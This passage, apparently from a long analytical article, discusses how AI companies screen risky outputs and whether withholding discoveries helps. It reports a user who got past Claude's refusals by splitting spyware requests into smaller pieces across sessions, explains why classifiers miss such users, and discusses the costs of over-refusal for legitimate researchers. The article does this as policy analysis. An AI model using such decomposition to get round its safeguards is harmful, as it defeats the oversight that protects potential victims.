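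Anthropic found several users of this kind. One was buying goods for customers in the Russian government and defence industry despite European trade controls. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers each looked mundane, but the buyer's briefings to a director, which Claude helped write, described the scheme as a way around the controls. Without those briefings, the account would have looked much like any purchasing clerk's. In another case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but did less well when the user split the work into smaller pieces over later sessions.

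Account reviews that start from repeated alarms may miss such users, because their requests may never set off a classifier. The company can also compare conversations only if it keeps them, and some business customers pay for services that don't store them. The chikungunya group reached Claude through one of these services. If a user has several accounts, or puts some questions to another company's model, each screener has only some of that user's requests.

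Some of the information needed for an attack may not be obviously about weapons. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release it. By then it had solved the chemistry, which is what a classifier for chemical weapons would be designed to detect. It still needed help with planning, and an events organiser could have asked the same kind of planning question for a harmless reason.

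### Rebuilding a secret from public sources

The best-known demonstration that public facts can add up to a weapon came from John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate. In the 1970s he set out to design a crude atomic bomb from public sources alone, to show how weak the boundary was between classified and unclassified knowledge. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him on the condition that Dyson would supply no classified information. Phillips used textbooks, declassified reports and enquiries to companies that sold explosives and other dual-use goods.

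Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. According to a summary of Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, he was most frightened by the first part, where Phillips described how he found the information. Dyson wrote that it "gave me the shivers" that a 20-year-old could collect it so quickly. In Bostrom's terms, the account of the search was an attention hazard.

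Nobody built the bomb, so the paper shows that a student could produce a design that worried an expert, but not that the bomb would have exploded. Phillips also had no plutonium. The case still shows why screening is difficult, because the librarians, the government office that sent him reports and the companies that answered his questions each handled something harmless. Only Dyson could have stopped the design from spreading, because nobody else both saw all of it and could understand it.

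*Fast Company* argues that language models can now do what Phillips did, but faster and across many more fields. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that asking a question and getting the information already synthesised is starkly different from searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing. This weakens the common defence that an answer is harmless because all of it is already on the web. Even when the facts are public, someone still has to find, choose and connect them, which is the work Judge Warren credited to Howard Morland.

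A model's synthesis may be wrong. Phillips had some training in physics and checked his design against textbooks, whereas a novice could pursue a plausible answer that doesn't work. But a screener could count on such an error to prevent harm only if the screener knew the answer was wrong.

### A new result may have no known use

Past cases such as the bird flu papers help with all of these judgements, but a discovery may resemble none of them.

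In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database for examples of one type of enzyme. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled the bacterial system behind CRISPR, the standard tool for editing genes, and Anthropic's chief executive said the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism.

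The researchers had not worked out what the sequences do. Nobody has suggested that they are dangerous, and the announcement was probably harmless. But a screener could not have said in advance what the discovery could be used for, because nobody knew.

CRISPR took a long time to become useful. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 without knowing what they were for, and the gene-editing tool did not arrive until 2012. Mathematics can take longer still. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody was likely to for many years. He was right for a while, but in 1977 three researchers at MIT used it to build the RSA cipher, and prime numbers have mattered to militaries and intelligence agencies since then.

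Sometimes the people closest to a hazard don't notice it. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a program they had used to design medicines and avoid toxic molecules. They had worked in the field for years without thinking of using it to find toxic molecules, until a conference on weapons control asked them to consider misuse. When they told the program to look for toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic. They made none of the molecules, so the predictions are untested.

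New biological designs pose a further problem because the surest way to find out whether a suspect design is dangerous to people would be to build and test it, which would create the danger. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any seen in nature. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, saw nothing in Anthropic's five cases that people couldn't have done without AI, but he called the risk of someone finding entirely new ways to make viruses more harmful "very real".

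### What can a screener do with a result that few people understand?

An expert reading one manuscript per working day would need almost three years to get through OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, and no single expert could follow all of them. A proof in Lean and the five physicists' reading of the Yang-Mills proof both help to show whether a result is correct, but neither gives any information about whether it is dangerous.

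A screener who doesn't follow the proof can still ask whether anything people use depends on the result being false, or on the problem being hard. For a fast way of factoring large numbers, the answer is obviously yes, and a cryptographer could tell from the statement of the theorem alone. For most theorems the answer will be no. This test takes little effort and catches known dependencies, but it would not have helped Hardy in 1940, before cryptography depended on number theory.

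The screener could also ask an AI model to explain the result and list its possible uses. This may reveal uses that a tired reviewer would miss. But the model might miss some too, and the list would be an attention hazard if it leaked.

A third choice is to delay publication while specialists look for harmful uses. A two-week delay was reasonable for the lattice papers because the reviewers knew which systems to worry about. For a result with no known use, reviewers would have no clear point at which to stop looking. Nearly any scientific result may one day prove dangerous, so a screener who withheld results for that reason would withhold nearly everything. The Energy Department's presumption that basic science is unclassified seems a better starting point, as long as a reviewer with a specific worry can overrule it.

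Results that few people can understand have also been results that few people can misuse, and this still offers some protection. The reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and could understand little of the results. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to run such specialised tools for their users within a few years and explain the results in ordinary language. A screener would then have to consider what a reader could do with the output and an AI model to interpret it. A paper that seemed too obscure to misuse when it was released could become usable later.

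### Theoretical limits on filters

Better filters would help with some of this, but no filter that judges meaning can be perfect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) proves that if a model can follow instructions of unlimited complexity, no program can correctly decide in every case whether the meaning of its output is forbidden. The proof doesn't rule out filters that are right about nearly all ordinary text, or controls that don't depend on meaning, such as limits on who can use the model.

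In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no filter using much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also proved that filtering outputs can be similarly intractable in some settings. Their results do not rule out filters as powerful as the model, or safeguards that use the model's internal workings.

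Both results show that a filter must fail against some possible request, but they don't estimate how often it fails against real ones. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can detect every harmful program, yet antivirus software is still worth having. Likewise, these results are not a good reason to give up filtering, though they do justify distrusting a company that claims its filter can't be beaten.

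Ball and colleagues' result offers some support for the internal probe in Anthropic's newer design, but it doesn't show that looking inside the model is enough. Neither proof explains what happened with the venom and toxin projects. The scientists described much of that work openly, and the classifier let it through because Anthropic had decided to allow it.

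## Does withholding help if others can find the same thing?

Withholding a result usually delays its spread rather than stopping it, because other people are working on the same problems with similar tools. The delay ends with rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the withheld result. How useful the delay is depends mostly on what defenders do in that time.

### Whom does withholding stop?

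Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, sort potential attackers by ability. The weakest could not use a dangerous result even if they read it, and the strongest could find it themselves. Publication mainly helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, who can apply the result but could not have discovered it. Withholding can therefore be useful even when a few very capable attackers will find the result themselves.

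Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every group accepts it, they all publish. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good rule for groups that might follow it, but it doesn't stop a group that will publish regardless, as Joliot's did in 1939.

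In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. They copied a method OpenAI had already described rather than rediscovering it. Once that method was public, withholding the model could only briefly delay others who were able to repeat the work.

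### A simple model of delay

Suppose defenders need a time D to prepare, and others take an average time T to rediscover the secret. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, however long the secret has lasted, the chance that the defence is ready first is e^(−D/T), where e is about 2.718. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Time to defend (D) | Average time to rediscovery (T) | Chance the defence is ready first | What it resembles |
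|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 78% | A software flaw that few people are looking for |
| 3 months | 4 months | 47% | The same flaw when several teams are searching with similar AI tools |
| 36 months | 12 months | 5% | A new pathogen that needs a vaccine, or a cipher that the whole world has to replace |

The first two rows could describe the same flaw. If one team would take 12 months on average to find it, the first of three equally good teams working separately would find it in an average of four.

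The chance depends only on the ratio of D to T, so halving the time needed for a defence helps as much as doubling the time to rediscovery. In the second row, either change would raise the chance from 47% to 69%. A company can hire engineers to write a fix faster, but it has little control over how fast its rivals search. If nobody works on a defence, D is infinite and the chance is zero.

The model is too pessimistic in one way, because it counts every rediscovery as a failure. A second finder may report the flaw privately instead of exploiting or publishing it. If only one finder in four would do harm, the average wait for a harmful one is four times as long, and the chance in the second row rises to 83%.

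Even in the third row, where the figure is 5%, withholding still gives an average delay of a year, which may be worth having if the danger is a pandemic. For some hazards, delay is the only benefit because no good defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, which would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but would not have helped anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

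Software is at the other extreme, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks one by one.

### Why the rate is not constant

The assumption of a constant rate of rediscovery is least safe for AI, because the searchers keep improving, and this matters far more when a secret must be kept for a long time. Suppose that rediscovery would take 12 months on average at today's rate, but the rate doubles every four months as models get better. A defence that takes three months to prepare then has a 72% chance of being ready before rediscovery, compared with 78% if the rate stayed constant. For a defence that takes a year, the chance is about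 3% instead of 37%.

The rate can also jump after rumours like those about the lattice papers, or when a newly released model finds on its first day what older models missed for months.

The jump matters more when the new model is open-weight, because the developer can't see who is searching. OpenAI can restrict what its own staff ask about ciphers, but, as The Free Press Journal notes, an outsider who finds a weakness with one of its open-weight models decides alone whether to report it privately or post it.

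How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025, and a UK AI Security Institute report that December put it at four to eight months. Both figures are about a year old and concern general ability, so the gap for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, could be quite different. A gap near this size would be long enough to write most software patches but much too short to replace a cipher.

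### The PHP flaws of 2026

The best recent evidence on rediscovery comes from two PHP flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that OpenAI's research chief reportedly cited in his warning to staff. PHP runs roughly 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. They had been in PHP for more than a decade before several teams found them within weeks of each other.

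According to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Calif found several ways to attack PHP on 1 August, and another firm, Wiz, found its first flaw on 19 August. Calif reported the problem to PHP's developers on 11 August. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), OpenAI reported the same underlying cause, also on 11 August, and Wiz followed on 24 August. The accounts differ on whether Wiz found the same flaws or another way to exploit the same cause.

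Wiz found a flaw in PHP while looking for something else. One of its researchers had asked an AI agent to check whether a bug in WordPress, a program for running websites, also affected a rival program. Financiarul's *O eroare PHP descoperită cu AI a dus la oprirea preventivă* (2026) reports that after eight hours the agent said it had failed but had noticed a problem in PHP itself. The researcher at first suspected the agent had made this up.

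These finds were not fully independent. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme, and both firms used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Wiz gave more credit to a Google model. Teams that put similar questions to the same model may well get similar answers, which would make rediscovery faster than you would expect from the number of teams. The Calif researcher also said he had used no models or tools that others couldn't get. If so, many other people could have found the flaws that August.

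The two firms found the flaws 18 days apart, and PHP released its patches 81 days after the first find. If T is 18 days and D is 81, the defenders have only about a 1% chance of finishing first under the model. A single interval is a very poor estimate of an average, and the PHP case is well known partly because the two finds were so close together. But the defenders did depend on who found the flaws second. Wiz told PHP's developers and then pooled its work with Calif's, in a group of about 15 people who relied on trust rather than contracts.

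### How the defenders used the time

The defenders had wasted much more time before that. In 2024 a developer working on PHP noticed signs of the first flaw. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and each proposed repair risked breaking other software, so work "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). The Foundation called the delay a structural failure. Once Calif had demonstrated an attack, the repair became the developers' top priority and took about ten weeks.

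The developers set an embargo, a delay of fixed length before publication, until 22 October. It failed in its last two days:

- On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, and the developers moved the release forward by a day. A consultant who had posted the numbers later apologised and said that a contact had told him there was no embargo.
- That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
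- On the morning of 21 October the security company Chainguard released software containing the patch more than six hours early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's complaint that attackers could now study the repair while other users were still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but told POLITICO that he had released the patch because attackers were already using the flaw. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* reports that others dispute this. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempted attacks before the flaws became public, but this does not show that any of them succeeded.

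The network company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks later, partly because the attack was harder to carry out on a real website than in a demonstration. Some break-ins may not be known yet. Wiz's technology chief thinks a leak a month earlier, with no patch ready, would have gone very differently, which would mean the embargo mostly worked even though it was broken.

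A patch protects only the people who install it, and almost 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received regular updates. Defenders could write the patch in secret, but they couldn't ask millions of website owners to install it without telling attackers that something was wrong. Anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* makes the same point about network-wide filters that block attacks, since attackers can send test requests and infer from the blocked ones what the filter is looking for. Fastly was criticising another vendor at the time, but the technical point is sound. Withholding a software flaw can therefore give defenders time to write a patch, but they have to distribute it in public.

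### Silence can be a clue

Withholding can also speed up rediscovery by showing that there is something to find. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov searched foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and almost nothing on fission from the leading American physicists. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

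Soviet spies had already reported on British and American plans for an atomic bomb, so Flerov's letter was not Moscow's only reason for starting its own program. But he correctly inferred from journals alone that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, because they had stopped publishing papers on fission.

Flerov could see the gap because those physicists had been publishing on fission until shortly before. An AI company that regularly published its attempts to break ciphers, including the failures, would create the same kind of record. If its reports on one cipher suddenly stopped, rivals would know which one to study. The company could hide the gap by delaying every report by the same few months, but this would also delay useful and harmless results.

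### When one holder is enough

Sometimes several laboratories have the same dangerous result and each must decide alone whether to release it. Suppose there are five, all well-meaning, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that at least one releases the result is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten laboratories it is about 65%.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe how a harmful action becomes more likely as more parties are able to take it alone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each party estimates the action's true value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but one overly optimistic estimate is enough for the action to be taken. If the action is harmful by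 an amount equal to a typical error, the chance that at least one of four parties takes it is about 50%, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

The paper's examples include *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war came, he changed his mind and told colleagues, which according to the paper set off the British bomb project.

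The curse applies to embargoes too. If 50 organisations receive a patch in advance and each has a 2% chance of acting early, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Lorenc believed he had a good reason to act early, and with that many recipients, someone will often believe the same.

These percentages hold only if the parties make mistakes independently. Laboratories that hire from the same universities and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous result is below 41%, but still at least 10%.

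### Remedies, and the case against them

The first of three kinds of remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This works poorly for information hazards, because sharing the evidence may spread the dangerous information, and a laboratory may not know who else has the result.

The second approach needs no communication. Each party assumes it is the most optimistic in the group, so it demands a stronger case before acting. In the paper's example, where the typical error is 1, a party deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two parties the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. A laboratory would have to guess how many others have the same result, but even a rough guess would make it more careful.

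The third remedy is for each party to keep its own opinion but let the group decide. The parties could follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse, because it leaves only one decision-maker. Biologists acted as a group in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines. National laws help less than they seem to, because if each country decides for itself, information that the others withhold can still be released in the most permissive country.

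One objection to deferring to the group is that it can suppress things that people ought to publish. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. The paper discusses this case and says it is "not at all clear" that its principle would have done more good than harm in the past. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as conceding that past cases count against the principle, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

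The paper replies that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. It also suggests that past societies were so conformist that a push towards acting alone did some good, and that this may no longer be true of science. The most useful reply concerns who votes, since Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. A vote among AI companies against disclosing a weakness in their own products would be a bad reason to stay silent, because it would exclude most of the people at risk from that weakness.

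When any one party can block an action, the curse works in reverse, and too many harmless actions are blocked. If five reviewers must all approve a harmless paper and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 41% of the time. A majority vote makes both wrongful release and wrongful blocking much less likely. With the same five reviewers, the chance that at least three are wrong is under 1%, provided that their mistakes are independent. The mistakes might not be independent if the reviewers are, for example, cryptographers who trained together and have just heard the same briefing.

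## What does screening cost the free flow of information?

Withholding a result delays everyone who would have used it, including people with good uses for it. This loss is hard to measure, because nobody can count the inventions people would have made with knowledge they never saw. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office made thousands of inventions secret and then released most of them at the same time.

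### What wartime secrecy did to invention

From July 1940 the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other subjects. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. Congress later extended the power to peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act.

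The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that release to study the effects. He combined data on nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979 with wartime records that identified 8,475 of the secret applications. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

Officials had picked out the important patents for secrecy, and later patents cited these more often than others of the same type and year. Comparing secret patents with the rest could therefore have made secrecy look helpful, so Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have been kept to secrecy for five years, but one who applied in 1945 for only a few months. As a further check, he had about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret.

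Among firms and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than similar patents that officials had considered but did not make secret, while secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely. The gap suggests that longer secrecy held back later inventors. It appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded, so Gross thinks a generation of follow-on inventions was lost but the original ideas were not forgotten.

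Firms also moved away from the affected fields. Compared with their records before the war, firms whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than firms with hardly any secret applications there. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms and those without military contracts accounted for most of the gap. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross points out that large firms should then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

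To study commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. This evidence covers only one company, and others may have sold substitutes.

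The secrecy also seems to have worked. For years, new technical words from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than other new words were, but in 1945 they suddenly became more common. That shows the information stayed out of print, but not that it was kept from spies.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Gross's evidence has limits even for patents. When he pooled all patent holders, he found no detectable effect of longer secrecy on citations, though one did appear among those without military contracts. The fields with the most secrecy orders also grew quickly before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

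In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) also found in peacetime data that patents placed under secrecy orders were followed by far fewer follow-on inventions than similar patents without such orders. The difference persisted after the orders ended. Earlier publication seems to have had the opposite effect. An article from the economics network CEPR reports that patenting and research spending rose after a US law made the Patent Office publish applications sooner, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the law because they expected it to stifle invention.

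These findings apply more to withheld discoveries than to refused answers, because other inventors couldn't look up a secret patent elsewhere. The effects on firms are also harder to apply to AI, because a secrecy order took away patent rights as well as the freedom to publish. Some firms probably changed direction because they had lost the profits. Even the shortest wartime orders lasted for months, so we can't use Gross's results to estimate how much harm the two-week delay to the lattice papers did, though it was presumably little.

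Gross's finding about military contractors may be the most useful one for AI. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable suppliers, and Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on citations to their patents. Contractors differed from other firms in many ways, so this doesn't prove that sharing was the reason. But it is consistent with the idea that restricting a result to vetted readers does less damage than withholding it from everyone. It also suggests that most of the harm falls on outsiders.

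### Why secrecy tends to spread

During the war, any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it early. Gross quotes an official who wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the secrecy order in place. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most cautious agency determined the outcome.

Even an official who decides alone has reason to be too cautious. People will ask who approved a release if it helps an enemy, but hardly anyone will complain if a harmless invention stays secret, because the people who could have used it don't know it exists. An official who cared only about avoiding blame would keep an invention secret even if releasing it were very unlikely to cause harm.

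The 9/11 Commission described the same incentives in its 2004 report. Officials who shared too much risked punishment, those who shared usefully got little reward, and nobody bore the consequences of classifying information without good reason.

Senior officials have suggested that over-classification is very common. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classification decisions were too restrictive. Both figures are informed guesses, but people who work within a secrecy system have little reason to exaggerate its failures.

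Unlike these officials, AI companies may lose customers to a rival if they refuse too many requests. That pressure is much weaker when a company withholds a discovery, because customers may never hear about it.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s, some US defence officials wanted tighter controls on university research because they believed the Soviet Union was using it to improve its weapons. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, is usually called the Corson report.

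The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, much of it with military uses, but found that very little had come from universities or open scientific communication. Some of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's advisers had told him otherwise. According to the news story *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, Corson said there was "simply no evidence" for a large outflow from universities.

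The panel also thought controls would weaken the country they were meant to protect. Scientists need results from other fields, including some that seem unrelated, and they need critics around the world to find their mistakes. Controls would also slow the flow of research into products, including military ones, and make it harder for universities to train scientists. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the country should stay ahead through faster progress. It added that a democracy needs an informed public.

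It recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- It would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or any other source was a friendly country that guarded the technology equally well.

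The panel suggested mild controls for a few cases that met all four conditions but did not justify classification. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project it funded. Researchers could send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse.

The conditions work surprisingly well for some AI discoveries. The lattice attack does not meet the third condition, because nobody could carry it out. The PHP flaws do not meet the fourth, because several teams found the cause within weeks. A short embargo was still sensible while developers wrote a patch. The conditions would need to change for biology, where a small group might do great harm with a method that would add nothing to a superpower's arsenal.

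In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), under which the products of fundamental research were to "remain unrestricted" to the maximum extent possible (White House, 1985). Agencies were to use classification if national security required control. Leaders of several research universities had argued for this approach, according to a policy document from LSUHSC, a health sciences university in Louisiana. Classification at least let researchers know whether a project was secret, whereas the Corson panel had complained that export controls were vague and hard to understand.

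*Continuing debate over science and secrecy* reports that NSDD-189 relieved academics, but warns that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole for further control. The directive allows restrictions under existing statutes, which include the export laws.

The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) also does little to open up the work of AI companies. It covers federally funded research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, which it distinguishes from proprietary research. A theorem proved at a university with a federal grant would probably count as fundamental research, but the same theorem from a company's unreleased model would be proprietary, and the company would not need a reason to keep it secret.

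### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

The Corson panel weighed the benefits of open science against the help it could give a foreign power. Shevlane and Dafoe ask more narrowly whether publishing something dangerous does more to cause harm or to prevent it, and their answer differs by field.

Besides the attackers' abilities, the answer depends on what defenders can do with the information. They gain little if they already know about the problem, or if no good defence exists. Even a good defence may be expensive to put in place. The comparison below applies their reasoning to three cases:

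| | Software flaw | Way to make a virus more dangerous | Program that imitates voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a good defence? | Usually, a patch that removes the flaw | Sometimes, but there is still no HIV vaccine | Only partly, since fakes can improve to escape detection |
| How quickly can people prepare it? | Often within weeks | Usually months or years | Some checks can start at once |
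| How does it reach everyone? | Over the internet | Through factories, clinics and injections | By people changing how they recognise each other |

The PHP flaws mostly support Shevlane and Dafoe's case for disclosing software flaws, since people could install the patch as soon as it was out. But publication also gave attackers a method to use against the many websites running outdated versions, which might never be patched. The case for disclosure is strongest when updates happen automatically.

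Biology is more mixed than the table suggests. In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine designers started work within days. The first authorisations based on large trials came that December, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine but far too slow to prevent the pandemic. Publishing the genome was clearly right, because the virus was already spreading and secrecy would have delayed only the defenders. Publishing may be wrong for a virus that exists only as a design, because an attacker could start work at once, while governments would be unlikely to make and distribute a vaccine against a disease that nobody has.

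The bird flu papers fall between these cases. Defenders can watch for the published mutations in wild viruses, but after they spot a dangerous strain, producing vaccines and giving them to people is still slow.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Many AI attacks exploit ordinary social habits, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, and they would lose something if they did. But Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion concerns methods for building AI. A software flaw that an AI model finds can be patched like any other, so a screener should consider the subject of an output rather than who or what produced it.

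Shevlane and Dafoe don't measure any of these effects. They also leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which could make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

### The burden on legitimate researchers

The harm to blocked users is more immediate. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter and cut blocks by about 85%, it evidently thought most of the earlier blocks did more harm than good. Many of the blocked users still got an answer, but a poorer one, because a weaker model responded instead.

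Average refusal rates can hide how unevenly this burden falls. At Anthropic's published refusal rate, a service with 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them. If one query in a thousand came from a specialist in toxins or dangerous pathogens, specialists would send 100,000 queries a day. In the extreme case where all the refusals fell on them, the service would refuse half of their queries, and almost nobody else would notice the filter. Kristian Andersen has complained that Claude may refuse to compare two Ebola genomes, which is the kind of problem an average can hide.

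Trusted access can remove much of this burden, but only for people who qualify. A vaccine researcher in Brazil, for example, had to wait until September 2026 even to apply for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind. Gross's small firms without government contracts were in a similar position.

Security researchers face the same problem, because looking for a flaw to repair begins much like looking for one to exploit. A filter that refused all requests to look for flaws would have blocked the question about WordPress that led Wiz to a flaw in PHP, and PHP's developers would have lost Wiz's help. Calif had already reported the underlying cause, so the delay might not have mattered in this case, but it would matter more if the refused researcher were the first to look.

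Refusal counts are a poor measure of the total damage from screening. A biologist whose request is refused may lose five minutes, switch to another company's model or give up a promising idea, and the company that refused it records all three the same way.

### Fewer people to find mistakes

When a company withholds a discovery, outsiders can't build on it or correct it. Mathematicians raised this problem about OpenAI's unpublished proof. The problem is worse for a dangerous result, because the reason for withholding the result also limits who may check it. A wrong claim that a cipher is weak could lead a government to replace a sound cipher at great expense, and wrongly claiming that a virus is harmless could be much more serious.

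The German mistake about graphite went uncorrected partly because American physicists had withheld their measurements. In that case the secrecy hurt the enemy, but a country or company that withholds results can just as easily keep a correction from its own allies, or from another team in the same building.

A small group of trusted reviewers can find many errors, but nobody can choose in advance everyone who would have something useful to add. In 1905 Albert Einstein was a patent clerk in Bern, and a list of people trusted with the latest physics would probably have included the leading professors and left him out. Some advances do come from a very small group, so a short list won't always do much harm, but the people drawing one up can't tell whether theirs will.

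### Knowledge held by a few

Withheld knowledge is still useful to those who have it. A software company that learns of a secret flaw can protect its own customers first, as Chainguard did with the PHP patch. A company with a withheld biology result could use it to develop drugs while its rivals don't know the result exists.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and countries disproportionate control over advances in AI. They also worry that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. When OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, one critic suggested that it was trying to create hype.

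Gross's results make the worry about concentration more plausible. Large firms suffered less from secrecy than small ones, and he notes that established firms might gain if secrecy held back their rivals. He did not show that any firm sought secrecy orders for this reason. There is also no good evidence that AI companies have used danger as a pretext for secrecy, but outsiders would have trouble telling a pretext from a real concern.

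### Would narrower rules solve the problem?

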